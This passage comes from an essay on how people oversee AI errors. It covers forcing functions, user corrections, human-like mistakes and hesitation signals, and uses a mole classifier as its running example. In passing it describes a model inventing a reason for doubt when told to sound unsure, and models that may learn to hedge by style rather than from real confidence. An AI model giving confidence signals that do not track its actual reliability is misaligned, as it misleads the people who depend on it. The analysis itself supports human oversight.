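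*AI Watchdog* mentions another failure, in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from an AI's advice among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The functions failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. People who enjoy it also benefited more on average in the experiment with meals. So a clinic that makes its dermatologists decide first shouldn't assume they will catch more errors. It would do better to plant known errors and count how many they catch.

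### Letting users correct the machine

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reports three experiments on whether people who correct a system's errors learn how often it makes them. Every system was right 80% of the time throughout. After each of three rounds, participants estimated how accurate it was.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed photographs in which a system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes. Overall, participants' estimates of the system's accuracy fell from the first round to the last. Estimates rose in the other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, which used a system that sorted passages into history and computer science and highlighted the words that had influenced it most.

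According to the paper's abstract, giving corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objective answer. The first experiment supports this only weakly. People who redrew the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but their trust and estimates of its accuracy didn't differ significantly from other people's. In the experiments with text, giving feedback made no clear difference.

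The researchers had excluded anyone who failed to recognise at least three-quarters of the errors, so the remaining participants saw false trends despite having noticed most of the errors. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a box around something that isn't a face is obviously wrong, while the highlighted words gave people time to accept the system's way of sorting. They did not test this explanation directly, and the tasks differed in other ways.

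A correction button is useful to the engineers who collect the corrections. A running count, such as "you corrected 6 of the last 30", would probably help users more, because they could judge the system's reliability from a record rather than an impression. The count would still leave out any errors they didn't notice.

### Mistakes and hesitation on the human model

Schneier and Sanders suggest a more radical approach, which is to build language models whose mistakes are more like human ones. Developers already train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and could use a similar method to give larger penalties for the mistakes that people find hardest to understand.

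The attraction is that people would know where to look for errors. A supervisor who checked only the high-school mathematics problems would catch half of the 68 errors that "Morgan" made in the earlier example. If those 68 errors were distributed across problems the way people's errors are, the same check would catch about 53, so the system would be easier to supervise even though it was no more accurate.

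But errors that are easier to locate can be harder to correct. Suppose the classifier misreads 100 moles and the dermatologist rereads all of them. If they are no harder for her than other moles, she corrects about 90. If the classifier fails on moles that she also finds hard, and she gets only half of those right, she corrects 50. Strange mistakes also tend to be easy to notice. In one of Schneier and Sanders's examples, a model proposes that cabbages eat goats, which people can tell is wrong without looking it up. Training that penalised only mistakes people find strange might leave the plausible ones, which are the hardest to notice.

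A simpler idea is to have machines show hesitation. Colombatto and Fleming found that people take a slow answer as a sign of doubt, so a designer could make a chatbot pause or write "hmm". Whether this helps depends on what triggers the pause. A *measured* signal responds to something that correlates with error, such as different answers across several runs of the model, while designers add a *performed* signal because it looks human.

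In the earlier example, only 2.3% of the readings the dermatologist made without hesitating were wrong. Suppose a classifier misreads 5% of moles and pauses at random. About 5% of the readings it gives without a pause will still be wrong, but a colleague who interprets its pauses like the dermatologist's will expect only 2.3%. Contrary to the original argument, the classifier then feels safer than it is because it seems to have a human weakness.

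The two kinds of signal can be hard to tell apart in practice. When Steyvers and colleagues told a model to sound unsure about a physics question it had answered correctly, it wrote that two carts stuck together might not move in the same direction. Words of doubt can be informative if a rule links them to the model's confidence, but the model invented this reason for doubt. Yona and colleagues want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They warn that a model might learn only the style, such as by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Even a signal that reflects the model's confidence would not reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

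A performed delay can still be useful because it gives people time to think. In the experiment with meals, the screen said "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, although there was no real AI. The wait was the same for every meal, so it didn't indicate which suggestions were wrong. An honest message, such as "take a moment to look for yourself", might have worked as well without suggesting that a machine was working hard. Fregosi and colleagues also cite research in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, because people misread probabilities. That may work in a simple task, but a designer who adjusts a confidence score to influence users needs to know which way they will misread it.

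### Errors a person would not make

For someone worried about added failures, the main weakness of this research is the kind of error people had to catch. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a typical chatbot experiment, a laboratory study in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers and measured how much of it ended up in people's work.

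| Experiment | Errors that people had to catch | Would a person make them? |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Real mistakes on exam and trivia questions | Often, since most participants found the exam questions hard |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Scripted wrong answers to logic puzzles | Yes |
| Spillner and colleagues | Wrong predictions about students, assigned at random | Yes |
| *Behavioral Indicators* | Plausible false statements | Often |
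| Buçinca and colleagues | Overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates | Sometimes |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | Missing a face, putting a box around something else, or confusing history with computer science | Rarely |

Only Honeycutt and colleagues clearly used errors that a person would rarely make, and those were easy to see. Some had a hidden trigger, like the classifier's errors on tilted photographs. The researchers had altered the text system so that it treated three computing words, including "hardware", as signs of history. They asked participants about the system's accuracy, the relevance of the highlighted words and their trust in the system, but not which words caused its errors. The errors in the experiment on students were random, so that experiment could not have shown the value of a design that helps people learn error patterns.

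The results on confidence are the least safe to apply to added failures. The classifier described earlier shows 97% on 800 readings, of which 24 are wrong. If 100 of those photographs are tilted and account for 20 of the errors, the classifier is right on only 80% of the tilted photographs and more than 99% of the others, but the screen shows 97% for both. The score is still perfectly calibrated over the 800 readings, but it gives a dermatologist no reason to recheck the tilted photographs before the others.

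Designs that make checking easier look more promising, because they don't require the system to detect where it is weak. For instance, the clinic could show an enlarged photograph of the mole beside each reading. But the dermatologist would still have to decide when to use it.

When engineers already know about a weakness, they can test for it directly and show the user the result. The clinic's software could rotate each photograph a few degrees in each direction, run the classifier on every version, and flag any mole whose score changes sharply, however high the classifier's confidence. This is like asking a chatbot the same question in different words. The dermatologist could then retake a flagged photograph or read the mole herself. The check would not catch an error that stays the same at every angle, or one caused by something nobody had thought to vary.
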